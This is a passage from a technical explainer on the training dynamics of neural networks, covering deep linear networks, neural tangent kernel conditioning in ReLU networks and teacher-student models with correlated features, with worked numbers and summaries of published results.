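|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 1.99 | 914 |
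| 2 | 690 | 3.98 | 2,750 |
| 3 | 2,230 | 5.97 | 13,300 |

Measured in steps, then, the second layer triples the training time instead of adding half.

The jump from two layers to three has another cause. For L equal layers the equation becomes du/dt = L·u^(2−2/L)·(s − λu), so at L = 3 the speed near zero is proportional to u^(4/3) instead of u. The delay then grows in proportion to 1/u0^(1/3), which is 1 divided by the starting size of each layer, instead of logarithmically. If each of the three layers starts at 0.01, as in the two-layer case, u0 is a millionth and training takes about 10,000 time units.

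### The exact solutions and their assumptions

These equations go back to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They apply the singular value decomposition to the covariance matrix between inputs and outputs, which breaks it into pairs of one input direction and one output direction, each pair with a strength s. They showed that when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the network can learn each pair independently, along its own S-shaped curve, in a time roughly proportional to 1/s.

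Two assumptions make this possible. First, each layer must pass each direction on to the next without mixing it with the others. Second, if the input variances are unequal, the eigenvectors of the input covariance matrix Σ must coincide with the input directions of the decomposition. Both assumptions are called alignment. A network that reproduces its own inputs automatically meets the second.

Small random starting weights meet the condition on the network only approximately. Saxe and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a network on 32 uncorrelated inputs, each paired with 1,000 output features, starting from random weights with a product of about a millionth. The learning curves stayed reasonably close to the formula, with some delay because the directions compete for hidden units at first. Saxe and colleagues also found similar curves on this task for a network with S-shaped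 (tanh) hidden units, though they expected the similarity to depend on the problem.

The other assumption is balance, meaning that a and b are equal. Gradient flow conserves a² − b², so layers that start unequal stay unequal. If C is the constant difference, the equation for u becomes

du/dt = √(C² + 4u²) × (s − λu).

With C = 1 (one layer starts at 1 and the other near zero), the speed no longer vanishes when u is small, and the logarithmic delay disappears. The difference direction takes about 256 time units, or about 1,140 steps with the step size reduced to account for the higher curvature of 4.45.

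*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) gives exact solutions for a family of such unbalanced starts. It shows that imbalance affects whether learning is lazy or rich. In lazy learning, the hidden representation hardly changes and the learning curves are exponential, while in rich learning the representation changes and the curves are S-shaped. Small initial weights usually lead to rich learning, but a large enough imbalance between the layers can make it lazy.

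Finite steps do not conserve the imbalance exactly. Ghosh and colleagues proved that when the step size is slightly above the stability limit, the weights oscillate around the minimum and the layers gradually become balanced. The curvature is also lowest when the layers are balanced.

Starting size matters even more in very deep networks. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with between 2 and 99 layers of weights on images of handwritten digits, choosing the best of twenty step sizes for each depth. All began with aligned weights and a product of 0.001. The number of steps rose with depth and then levelled off, while the best step size fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth. In theory, the extra delay stays finite even at infinite depth, but it is proportional to 1/u0. The number of steps did not grow with depth when the networks started from random orthogonal matrices, which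 preserve the length of every vector and keep u0 close to 1. Training with the usual independent random weights took more steps as depth increased, even when the weights were scaled to preserve the average length, because a product of many such matrices shrinks vectors in most directions almost to zero.

### Why items that share most properties separate last

In the two-feature regression, gradient descent learns the difference direction slowly because the inputs hardly vary along it. A deep network can also be slow to separate two completely different inputs if their correct outputs are nearly the same. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses this effect to explain why children and networks learn to tell animals from plants before they can tell a canary from a salmon.

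In their small example the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each has its own input unit, so no two inputs resemble each other. The network has to predict seven properties: one shared by all four items, one shared by the animals, one shared by the plants, and four that each belong to a single item. The decomposition gives a pattern common to all the items, a contrast between animals and plants, and a contrast within each of the two pairs. Their strengths are in the ratio √7 to √3 to 1. With two layers, learning time is roughly inversely proportional to strength, so separating the canary from the salmon takes about 1.7 times as long as separating animals from plants.

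A one-layer model trained on the same data learns every contrast at the same speed, because its rate depends only on the input variance, which is the same for all four items. Depth therefore creates the delay here, whereas in the regression with similar inputs, one layer is already slow and depth only adds to the time.

Until the two-layer network has learned the contrast between canary and salmon, it predicts the average of their properties for both. It therefore predicts flight for both at about half the canary's correct value, and later unlearns this for the salmon. This resembles the (½, ½) state in the two-feature regression. Saxe and colleagues prove that a one-layer model with these inputs never goes through such a phase, because each of its predictions moves steadily towards the correct value.

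The same calculation works for large family trees of items. If every branch splits into the same number of branches, the time to learn the distinctions at a given level grows roughly as the square root of the number of branches at that level. When each branch splits in two, each level takes about 1.4 times as long to learn as the level above it.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli also analyze similar inputs in the *Supplementary Information* to that paper. A network receives a rectangle's width and height, which are correlated, and must output how much the width exceeds the height. The target depends only on the difference direction, and the training time rises steeply as the correlation ρ approaches 1. The supplement gives a time proportional to (1 − ρ)^(−3/2), but one of its equations contains a stray factor λ. Without that factor, the time is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ) if the correct weight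 is fixed, as above. If the target is rescaled to have variance 1, as in the rectangle task, the time is proportional to (1 − ρ)^(−1/2), again ignoring logarithms.

Rescaling the target shortens the training time but can increase the number of steps. At ρ = 0.99, with features of mean 0 and variance 1, it raises the correct weight from 1 to 10 and cuts the training time from 690 to about 80 time units. But larger weights also make the loss steeper along the common direction, where the target requires no weight, so the largest stable step becomes ten times smaller. Training then takes about 1,600 steps, compared with 1,370 for the original target.

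### One output and unequal variances

The regression with target y = x1 does not satisfy the alignment condition. The correct weights are β = (1, 0), so the covariance between the inputs and the target is Σβ = (1, 0.99). This vector is only 0.3 degrees away from the common direction, but it is not an eigenvector of Σ. The network also has a single output, so the common and difference directions have to share the same second-layer weights and cannot evolve independently.

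Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, analysed this situation for two-layer networks. In their model, one input direction, the spike, has a larger variance than all the others:

Σ = σ²(I + kμμᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix, μ is a vector of length 1 along the spike and k is the size of the spike. Watanabe and colleagues write ρ for the spike size, which is easy to confuse with the similarity ρ used here. The two-feature regression fits their model exactly, with σ² = 1 − ρ, μ equal to the common direction and

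k = 2ρ/(1 − ρ).

When two features have a similarity of 0.99, the spike size is 198, one less than the condition number κ. A ρ of 20 in the paper would correspond to a similarity of 0.91. The model also has an alignment parameter A, the cosine of the angle between the spike and β. For y = x1, A is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Suppose all the weights start very small. Products of three weights are then negligible, and the rest of the gradient pushes the first layer along Σβ. Both layers grow exponentially at the rate S, the length of Σβ, while the part of the first layer perpendicular to Σβ stays near its tiny starting size. All the hidden units therefore come to respond to the same combination of inputs and differ only in strength.

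This reduces the whole network to three numbers. Let a be the overall size of the second layer, p the size of the first layer along Σβ, and q its size along the perpendicular direction that the network still needs in order to reach β. Balance gives a² = p² + q², which leaves two equations:

dp/dt = S·a − a²(λ1·p − ν·q)

dq/dt = a²(ν·p − λ2·q)

Here λ1 and λ2 are the input variances along the two directions, and ν is minus the covariance between them. The perpendicular direction is chosen so that ν is positive. The network's effective input weights are a·p and a·q. Watanabe and colleagues prove that the error of this reduced description stays proportional to the size of the starting weights throughout training.

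At ρ = 0.99, S is 1.41, λ1 is 1.99, λ2 is 0.01005 and ν is 0.00995. Training has two phases. In the early phase p follows the S-shaped curve of a single direction, on a timescale of

ln(S/(λ1·r²)) / (2S),

where r is the size of the starting weights. For r = 0.01 this is about 3 time units. p then levels off near √(S/λ1) = 0.84, where the effective weights are (0.5025, 0.4975). The two-layer network has arrived at practically the same place as the one-layer model, next to (½, ½).

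In the later phase, the term ν·p makes q grow, and the weights turn from Σβ towards β. Watanabe and colleagues derive an upper limit on how long this takes. With c = ν/λ2, q gets from near zero to a fraction f of its final value within

(1/λ2) × [ c·arctan(fc) + ½ ln(1 + f²c²) + ln(1/(1 − f)) ],

provided p does not fall below its final value on the way. For f = 0.95 the limit is about 404 time units. Solving the two equations for this example gives about 275. The limit is too high because it uses the final value of p, 0.71, throughout, whereas p starts at 0.84 and falls gradually. But the factor 1/λ2 is real, and for very similar features λ2 is close to 1 − ρ. The turn towards the correct weights is therefore as sensitive to similarity as the one-layer model.

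Tiny starting weights delay learning much less in this regression than they do when the directions are independent. The effective weight along the difference direction reaches 99% of its correct value after about 420 time units, slightly sooner than the 460 of the one-layer model. The common direction is learned first, which makes the shared second-layer weights large before most of the learning along the difference direction takes place. There is still a logarithmic delay, but it occurs in the early phase, when growth is fast. Reducing the starting product from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰ adds about 5 time units here, compared with 690 for a direction that has to grow on its own.

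Even so, the one-layer model takes fewer steps, 914 compared with about 1,260 for the two-layer network, because the extra layer raises the largest curvature from 1.99 to 2.99.

This advantage depends on the target. If the target is the difference between the features, as in the rectangle task, then A = 0 and S is only 0.01, so nothing grows quickly and the full delay returns. The later phase also disappears, because ν is zero whenever β lies exactly along the spike or at right angles to it. ν is also zero when the variances are equal (k = 0), which is why the earlier exact solutions contain only S-shaped growth along fixed directions.

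Watanabe and colleagues checked their description on a network with 30 inputs and 50 hidden units, trained on 10,000 examples with σ² = 1, a spike size of 20, A = 0.3 and starting weights of size 10⁻⁵. The full network's path closely matched that of the two-variable system, first running along Σβ and then turning sharply towards β. For these settings, the formulas give about 1.7 time units for the early phase and at most 4.2 for the later one, so both are easy to see in the training loss. In the two-feature regression, by contrast, the later phase is roughly a hundred times as long as the early one and begins when the training loss has already fallen to 0.0025.

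In the experiments, a larger spike and a stronger alignment both gave a lower training loss throughout. But a stronger alignment also reduces λ2, which slows the later phase. A low training loss is therefore as misleading here as with one layer.

### Cases without an exact solution

Watanabe and colleagues could solve the two-variable system exactly only in the special cases where ν is zero. For the later phase they have only the upper limit, which assumes two layers, small starting weights, a single spike and unlimited examples. (They have a separate formula for the test error when there are fewer examples than inputs.) The problem is still unsolved for several spikes, for variances that fall off gradually, as they do in most natural data, and for deeper networks when the variances are unequal and not aligned with the task. They cite earlier work suggesting that exact solutions for general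 input covariances may be unattainable.

Dominé and colleagues give solutions for a wide range of starting weights, but they assume that inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which excludes similar features. They also require the number of hidden units to equal the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller.

*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) allows a spike in the inputs and any number of layers, in the limit of infinitely wide networks, but its exact result covers only the first step of gradient descent. That step begins the early phase and adds a single new component to the representation in each hidden layer. The covariance between inputs and targets determines this component, which is larger in later layers. For the turn towards the correct weights in a deep network, the practical option is to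 integrate the equations numerically, which takes little computation when there are only a few input directions.

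## How ReLU units pull similar inputs apart in wide networks

Unlike the linear networks above, most networks put a nonlinearity between the layers. A common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a very wide network, ReLU units make gradient descent much faster at giving different outputs to two nearly identical examples, but they may make no difference for two nearly identical features.

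### The neural tangent kernel

When gradient descent corrects the output at one example, the outputs at other examples move too. How much they move depends on the inner product of two gradients:

K(x, z) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(z),

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) from the earlier discussion of measuring similarity in a network. Write r_i for the prediction minus the target on example i. Under gradient flow on half the mean squared error of n examples,

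dr_i/dt = −(1/n) Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) r_j.

The error along each eigenvector of the n × n kernel matrix therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to that eigenvector's eigenvalue. In a linear model, the kernel matrix is the Gram matrix.

K usually changes during training, but *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), which introduced it, showed that it stays constant in infinitely wide networks. In a very wide network, so many weights contribute to the output that small changes to each are enough to change it, and the gradients stay nearly the same. The network then trains like a linear model whose inputs are the gradients ∇f(x), so the earlier formulas for eigenvalues and step counts apply to it, but not to networks whose hidden features change substantially during training.

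For two inputs whose gradients have the same length and are at an angle φ, the eigenvalues have the same form as those of the Gram matrix, up to a common factor. They are proportional to 1 + cos φ for the sum of the two outputs and 1 − cos φ for their difference. If the inputs are a gull and a sparrow on the same stretch of lake and their gradients are nearly equal, any step that raises the output for the gull raises it almost as much for the sparrow, so the two outputs can move apart only through the small difference between the gradients.

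### From the input angle to the gradient angle

Liu and Hui worked out how φ depends on the angle θ between the inputs, for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights. In a linear network φ equals θ at any depth. Extra layers only multiply the whole kernel by a constant, which the smaller stable step size cancels. (The S-shaped delays of deep linear networks came from small starting weights, and the starting weights here are not small.)

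A ReLU network is different because its units switch on and off. A unit with random weights is on for half of all inputs, and the probability that it is on for exactly one of two inputs separated by an angle θ is θ/π. The gradient for the weights entering a unit is proportional to the input x if the unit is on, and zero if it is off. Each unit that is on for both inputs contributes order θ² to the squared difference between their gradients, while each unit that is on for only one contributes order 1. Only a fraction θ/π of units are on for exactly one input, but their total contribution is of order θ, which far exceeds the order θ² total from the other units when θ is small.

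With L hidden layers and θ much smaller than 1/L, Liu and Hui's result is

cos φ ≈ (1 − Lθ/2π) cos θ.

The slow eigenvalue 1 − cos φ is then about Lθ/2π + θ²/2, compared with only θ²/2 for the linear network. The table shows results from the exact formula for two inputs separated by θ = 0.01 radians (0.57 degrees). The last column gives the number of steps needed to reduce the error in the difference between the outputs by a factor of 100, using a step size of 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

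| Hidden layers | Slow eigenvalue | κ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, any depth | 0.00005 | 40,000 | 184,000 |
| 1 ReLU layer | 0.0016 | 1,217 | 5,600 |
| 2 | 0.0032 | 619 | 2,850 |
| 5 | 0.0080 | 251 | 1,150 |
| 10 | 0.0157 | 126 | 580 |

At θ = 0.01, a single hidden ReLU layer makes separation about 33 times faster than in the linear model. The advantage grows as the inputs get closer, because training time scales as 1/θ instead of 1/θ². Reducing θ from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the number of steps by 100 in the linear model but only by about 10 in the network. The gain is modest for less similar inputs. At a cosine of 0.99, one hidden layer reduces κ from 199 to 61.

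The calculation also assumes enough units for some of them to switch on or off between the two inputs. At θ = 0.01, only 0.32% of units do. A single hidden layer of 512 units has 1.6 such units on average, and about one random network in five has none. A network with none separates this pair hardly any faster than a linear model would.

### Why hidden angles shrink while gradient angles grow

Liu and Hui also found that each ReLU layer brings the inputs slightly closer together. If two inputs enter a layer at angle θ, the hidden outputs leave it at an angle θ′ given by

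cos θ′ = (1 − θ/π) cos θ + (1/π) sin θ,

which for small θ is about θ − θ²/3π. In the limit of infinite depth the hidden outputs of all inputs point in the same direction. It may seem strange that such a network can separate inputs faster than a shallow one.

ReLU units pull similar inputs apart because their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the switching point, while their output changes continuously. If a unit is on for only one of two similar inputs, its output is close to zero for both, but its slope is 0 for one and 1 for the other. The gradient for each layer's weights multiplies the outputs entering that layer by a signal that comes back from the network's output through the slopes of all the later units. For each layer, the cosine between the two inputs' gradients is therefore the cosine between their incoming hidden outputs, which rises towards 1 with depth, multiplied by a factor of 1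 − θ/π for each ReLU layer the returning signal crosses, with θ measured at that layer. The cosine for the whole gradient is an average of these products over all the layers.

In the one-hidden-layer case at θ = 0.01, the output weights alone would give a slow eigenvalue of 0.00005, no better than the linear model. The weights entering the hidden units alone would give 0.0032, and the average of the two is 0.0016. Both effects are easy to see at wider angles. For two inputs 30 degrees apart, the hidden outputs are only 19 degrees apart after ten layers, but the gradients are 58 degrees apart.

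So a very wide ReLU network loses the whole benefit if its hidden layers stay fixed and only the output weights learn. Depth then makes separation slightly slower. This depends on ReLU outputs having a positive average, which gives all inputs something in common. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* proves that, for nonlinear activations with a suitable normalisation, depth improves conditioning even when only the top layer learns. For example, if the ReLU is shifted to have an average output of zero and then rescaled, each layer multiplies 1 − cos θ for a close pair by about 1.47. But the paper also finds that functions computed by deep random networks become exponentially harder to learn as depth increases.

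### More than two examples

Liu and Hui's theorem that deeper networks have a lower κ covers only two examples separated by a small angle. For larger datasets, they prove that a network with one hidden layer is better conditioned than a linear model when only the weights into that layer are trained. For deep networks with many examples, the evidence comes from experiments.

The experiments measured the kernel at the start of training on five datasets: 2,000 random points in five dimensions, three sets of small images (MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN) and 50,000 frames of recorded speech from Librispeech. The networks had 0 to 10 hidden layers with 512 units per layer. The results are averages over five random starts. On every dataset, the ReLU networks had a larger minimum angle between gradients and a smaller κ than linear networks of the same shape, and κ fell steadily with depth.

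They then trained ReLU networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers on MNIST, FashionMNIST and the speech data. On all three datasets, training loss fell faster in deeper networks. This fits the theory but does not isolate the cause of the speedup, because deeper networks of the same width also have more weights, and at 512 units the kernel can change during training. The experiments also used cross-entropy loss rather than squared error, took each step on a batch of 500 examples, and included no linear networks for comparison. The curves show the average training loss, so they do not show whether the speedup came from the most similar pairs. They also do not show test accuracy.

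*Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) gives upper and lower bounds on the smallest eigenvalue for inputs of length 1 and a sufficiently wide hidden layer. Both hold with high probability over the starting weights. If δ is the smallest distance between any two inputs, the smallest eigenvalue is at most of order δ. It is at least of order δ², apart from a factor that depends on the dimension, provided that no input is closer than δ to the exact opposite of another. For a close pair, δ is almost the same as θ. At δ = 0.01, the upper bound is of order 0.01 and the lower bound, ignoring the dimension factor, is of order 0.0001.

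The upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue follows from the closest pair alone. The squared distance between the pair's two gradients is of order δ, as calculated above, and adding other examples cannot increase that eigenvalue. One hidden layer of ReLU units therefore cannot reduce training time below order 1/δ in the worst case. The lower bound is harder to prove because it has to hold for every arrangement of the examples and every combination of their errors, including combinations that might be slower to learn than any single pair.

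The δ² may come from the method of proof. In a long row of inputs evenly spaced along a short arc, errors that alternate in sign have about half the eigenvalue of a single pair, which is still of order δ. The dimension factor also makes the guarantee very weak. For three-dimensional inputs and δ = 0.01, this factor is about 0.0004, before any unknown constants.

For n points drawn uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions, the bounds become n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 points, these are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ in three dimensions, but 0.69 and 0.83 in 100 dimensions. Random high-dimensional inputs are rarely similar, so the difficulty arises mainly in data with near-duplicates, such as successive frames of a video.

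For deep networks, Karhadkar and colleagues prove a lower bound of order δ⁴ and an upper bound proportional to the number of layers. These bounds are too far apart to show whether depth helps.

### Similar features gain less than similar examples

The condition number κ describes the slowest-shrinking pattern of errors that any target could produce. Improving κ may not help with a particular target, as in the two-feature regression.

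Suppose that each input x is as likely as its mirror image −x, as it is when the features are Gaussian with mean zero. The target y = x1 changes sign when x does. If the network's output starts at zero, its errors change sign in the same way, and only the part of the kernel that flips sign with the input affects them. For one hidden layer without biases (constants added inside the units), Liu and Hui's formulas give

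½[K(x, z) − K(x, −z)] = x · z,

which is exactly the kernel of the linear model. An infinitely wide ReLU network therefore computes the same function as the two-weight regression at every moment of training. At ρ = 0.99 it needs the same 460 time units to learn the difference direction. The largest stable step is almost the same too, since the kernel's largest eigenvalue is at most 2, compared with 1.99.

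Adding more layers may not help either. The kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. In the earlier version of the example, where x1 and x2 are each +1 or −1, the rare exceptions are already at right angles to the other examples, so at any depth the errors on them still shrink 199 times as slowly as those on the other examples. ReLU units reduce the delay caused by small angles between examples, but not the delay caused by rarity.

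The mirror-image argument also explains why Karhadkar and colleagues have to treat opposite inputs as if they were close. If a dataset in d dimensions contains more than d pairs of exactly opposite inputs, some pattern of errors that flips sign between opposites produces no gradient in the one-hidden-layer network. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero, however far apart the pairs are.

### Whether deeper is better

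When a network separates similar inputs faster, less of what it learns from one input carries over to new ones. If a very wide network starts with an output of zero and is trained on a single example with target 1, its prediction for another input of the same length is cos φ. The slow eigenvalue, 1 − cos φ, is therefore also the fraction of the label that doesn't carry over to the other input. With ten hidden layers, 98.4% of the label still carries over at θ = 0.01, so the loss is harmless. But for inputs 30 degrees apart, 87% carries over in a linear model, 80% with one hidden layer and 53% with ten.

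*Better NTK Conditioning* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) shows that at infinite depth, the gradients of any two inputs are the same angle apart, however similar the inputs are. (The earlier version by Liu and Hui had suggested a right angle.) Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated that κ for deep ReLU networks tends to (m + 3)/3, where m is the number of training examples. This corresponds to a cosine of ¼, or an angle of about 75.5 degrees. A training image's label then affects the prediction for a near-duplicate no more than the prediction for an unrelated image. If the labels average zero, the network predicts zero for every new input.

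For nearly identical inputs, ordinary networks are far from this limit. At θ = 0.01, halving the angle between the hidden outputs takes about 940 ReLU layers. But as the 30-degree example shows, moderately similar inputs lose much of their influence on each other in far fewer layers.

Xiao and colleagues studied the same trade-off by varying the size of the starting weights. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs by a factor χ. With small starting weights, χ is below 1 (the ordered phase), all inputs become alike, and κ grows exponentially with depth. These networks are slow to train, but what they learn carries over to new data. With large starting weights, χ is above 1 (the chaotic phase), similar inputs become unrelated, and κ tends to 1. The usual scaling of ReLU networks puts them on the boundary between the phases, at χ = 1, where κ settles at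 a finite value and the influence of the training labels on new inputs fades in proportion to 1/depth.

Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 400 combinations of depth and starting weight size. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy, but test accuracy was around 10%, no better than guessing among the dataset's ten classes. They compare these networks to hash functions, which give unrelated outputs for almost identical inputs. They conclude that in very wide and deep networks, good conditioning seems to lead necessarily to poor generalisation.

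At moderate depths this is a matter of degree, and Liu and Hui's training curves don't show where the harm begins to outweigh the benefit. That point also depends on early stopping. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) shows that a very deep, infinitely wide ReLU network still makes useful predictions if its depth and stopping time grow suitably with the size of the dataset.

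The kernel may not describe real networks well when they are deep. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that if depth and width grow together, the kernel of a ReLU network remains random however large the network is. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) notes that infinite-width approximations often get worse as depth increases. The kernel's predictions are therefore more reliable for networks with one or two wide layers than for networks with fifty layers.

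### Smooth activations

The change from 1/θ² to 1/θ comes entirely from the kink in the ReLU. In a network of smooth units, such as tanh, each unit's slope changes by an amount proportional to θ between two similar inputs instead of jumping, so the squared distance between the gradients is of order θ², as in a linear model. At a given depth, the nonlinearity can still speed up separation, but only by a factor that stops growing as the inputs get closer.

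Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025), in *MLPs at the EOC*, measured the effect of the kink's strength for activations of the form as + b|s|, where s is the input to the unit. What matters is

Δ = b²/(a² + b²),

which is 0 for a linear unit, ½ for the ReLU and 1 for the absolute value. For a close pair and one hidden layer, their formulas give a slow eigenvalue of about Δθ/π. The absolute value therefore separates such a pair twice as fast as the ReLU. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead of replacing them with zero, has Δ = 0.40 and is about 20% slower than the ReLU. Terjék and González-Sánchez recommend a Δ close to 1 because it gives the best conditioning at a given depth. By the same calculation, though, it also makes labels carry over less to neighbouring inputs.

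Very deep smooth networks can also treat all inputs alike. At χ = 1, Xiao and colleagues found that κ tends to (m + 2)/2, which corresponds to a gradient angle of about 70.5 degrees for every pair. For a close pair this takes on the order of 1/θ² layers, compared with 1/θ for the ReLU. Larger starting weights separate close inputs in far fewer layers. With χ = 1.5, two inputs at θ = 0.01 become largely unrelated after about 25 layers, but the network is then in the chaotic phase, where the CIFAR-10 networks did no better than guessing.

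## When hidden units settle on the average of two similar features

In the very wide networks above, the hidden features hardly change during training. Narrower networks, and networks that start with small weights, must learn useful features by turning their hidden units towards those features. Two similar features pull a unit in nearly the same direction, so it can end up between them. Under some conditions, it stays there however long training lasts.

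Theorists study this with teacher-student models. The teacher is a network with fixed weights that produces the targets, and the student is a network of the same form that gradient descent trains to copy it. Because the teacher's weights are known, it is easy to check which of them the student has found. A teacher with k hidden units computes

y = g(v1·x) + … + g(vk·x),

where g is the activation and each direction v has length 1. The student computes g(w1·x) + … + g(wn·x) with n units of its own. The inputs are usually uncorrelated Gaussian variables with variance 1, so each v·x is a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between two of these features equals the inner product of their directions, called their overlap. The overlap of two teacher directions is therefore the similarity ρ of the features they compute.

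### Searching for a direction

Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2025), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, analysed students whose units always have length 1. They used the correlation loss, which is a constant minus the average product of the student's output and the target. Under this loss each unit moves independently of the others, so it is enough to follow one.

How a unit moves depends on the shape of g. We can write any activation as a constant plus multiples of the Hermite polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, which are uncorrelated with each other for Gaussian inputs. Let p be the lowest of these degrees that g contains. If p = 1, g has an overall upward or downward trend, and even a linear model could learn something about the teacher. If p = 2, g has no such trend but varies with the size of its input. If p = 3, neither a straight line nor a parabola fits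 g better than a constant. The simplest example is s³ − 3s.

For an activation with a single piece of degree p, scaled to variance 1, the loss of one unit is

constant − (u1^p + … + uk^p), where uj = w·vj.

In d dimensions, a random unit starts almost at right angles to every teacher direction, with each uj around 1/√d. The pull towards a direction is proportional to uj^(p−1), which is tiny at first. Şimşek and colleagues proved that the search time is of order d^(p/2−1) for p of 3 or more, and of order ln d for p = 2. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 therefore makes the search 10 times longer at p = 3 and 100 times longer at p = 4. The proof assumes far fewer teacher directions than inputs, no negative overlaps between those directions, and positive starting values of uj.

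Two nearly identical features pull a hidden unit in nearly the same direction, which roughly halves the search time in this phase. Noise slows the search. In *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs*, Brito (2026) simulated a single unit that learned hidden features from one example at a time, and its learning time grew almost as fast as the square of the number of inputs.

After the search, if the teacher directions are at right angles and p is at least 3, the unit converges to the direction that was nearest at the start, because that direction's lead never shrinks. Each unit is equally likely to start nearest to any of the k directions, so a student with exactly k units will probably miss some. When k is large, a little more than k ln k units are enough to find them all with high probability. For ten directions, about 46 units keep the chance of missing any below roughly 10%.

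### The overlap at which the average becomes a minimum

Now suppose every pair of teacher directions has the same overlap ρ. By symmetry, the gradient vanishes when a unit points along their average. Moving off the average brings the unit closer to some directions and further from others. Raising uj to the power p favours being very close to one direction over being fairly close to all of them, but this advantage outweighs the losses only if the directions are far enough apart. Şimşek and colleagues proved that the average is a saddle, a point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, as long as

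ρ < (p − 2)/(k + p − 2).

Above this threshold it is a local minimum, and a unit near it cannot leave.

| Teacher directions k | Lowest degree p | Threshold overlap | Angle between directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/3 | 70.5° |
| 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 60° |
| 10 | 3 | 1/11 | 84.8° |
| 10 | 4 | 1/6 | 80.4° |

These overlaps are small. A linear regression with two features correlated at 1/3 needs only about four steps to reduce its error a hundredfold, but at the same overlap a hidden unit with p = 3 is close to permanently losing the distinction between them. If there are ten directions, they have to be almost at right angles to avoid this.

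The average is a local minimum exactly when κ, the condition number of the matrix of overlaps between the teacher directions, is greater than p − 1. This matrix has largest eigenvalue 1 + (k−1)ρ and smallest eigenvalue 1 − ρ, and the proof compares the first with p − 1 times the second. For two features with ρ = 0.99, κ is 199, so only an activation with no piece below degree 201 would escape the trap.

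Most activations mix several degrees. For these, the theorem guarantees that the average is a saddle below the threshold for the lowest degree and a local minimum above the threshold for the highest. It does not determine what the average is between the two thresholds.

For two directions and p = 3 or 4, once ρ passes the threshold, the average is the only minimum of the loss between them, so a unit that starts between them must go to the average. Even just below the threshold, units can settle well away from the teacher directions. At p = 3 and ρ = 0.3, a unit comes to rest 16 degrees from the nearest teacher direction and 21 degrees from the average. In simulations with two directions, Şimşek and colleagues saw units switch abruptly from the nearest direction to the average at an overlap close to the predicted one. The small difference from the prediction may be due to very slow convergence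 near the threshold. When they held the overlap at 0.2 or 0.3 and raised the number of directions from 1 to 20, units again moved from single directions to the average.

### Why squared error makes units repel one another

The threshold belongs to the correlation loss, which theorists use because it keeps the units independent. Networks usually train on squared error or cross-entropy. If f is the student's output and y the target, the squared-error loss is

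½ average of (f − y)² = constant − average of f·y + ½ average of f².

The correlation loss leaves out the last term, which pushes similar student units apart. That term contains the average product of every pair of student units, and this product is largest when the two units point the same way.

Suppose there are two teacher directions with an overlap of 0.5, two student units, and p = 3. The mean of f·y is 2.60 when both units are on the average direction and 2.25 when each unit is on its own teacher direction, so the correlation loss is lower at the wrong solution. But two units on the average direction produce an output that is too large, with a mean f² of 4 compared with 2.25 for the correct student. The squared-error loss accounts for this, and is 0.53 at the average direction and 0 at the correct solution.

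With squared error, two units of length 1, two directions and a single degree p of at least 2, the average is a saddle point whenever the overlap ρ between the directions is below 1. When the directions are very similar, the units leave the average at a rate proportional to 1 − ρ. The permanent failure therefore becomes a delay, which depends on similarity in the same way as in linear regression.

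Şimşek and colleagues compared the correlation loss with squared error in simulations with two teacher directions and ten student units. When every unit started nearer to the same direction, training with the correlation loss never found the other direction, while training with squared error did. In other runs with 1,000 inputs, squared error also reduced the loss sooner, though perhaps only by a constant factor. All these comparisons used teacher directions at right angles, so they show that repulsion helps units spread out but do not test whether it helps with similar features.

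Şimşek and colleagues' theory excludes ReLU units, which have p = 1. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a teacher and a student that have two ReLU units each. It proves that under the correlation loss, the average of the two teacher directions is the single best direction for student units of length 1, even when the teacher directions are at right angles. Adding student units does not change this. Under squared error, it proves that every stationary point with both student units non-zero is either a correct solution or a saddle, provided the teacher directions are at most 90 degrees apart.

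Training from small weights has two phases. While the weights are small, the f² term in the squared error is negligible, so the loss acts like the correlation loss and both units turn towards the average. As the weights grow, the units begin to repel each other and eventually split along the difference between the teacher directions.

The two-feature example shows how slow the split can be. If x1 and x2 still have a correlation of 0.99 but the target is ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), a student with both units on the average computes almost exactly ReLU(x1 + x2). This differs from the target only when x1 and x2 have opposite signs, which happens in 4.5% of examples, and the difference is the smaller of the two absolute values. The training loss is about 0.000075, compared with 0.995 for a student that always outputs zero. On decorrelated data, the same student has a loss of 0.091, about 1,200 times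 as high.

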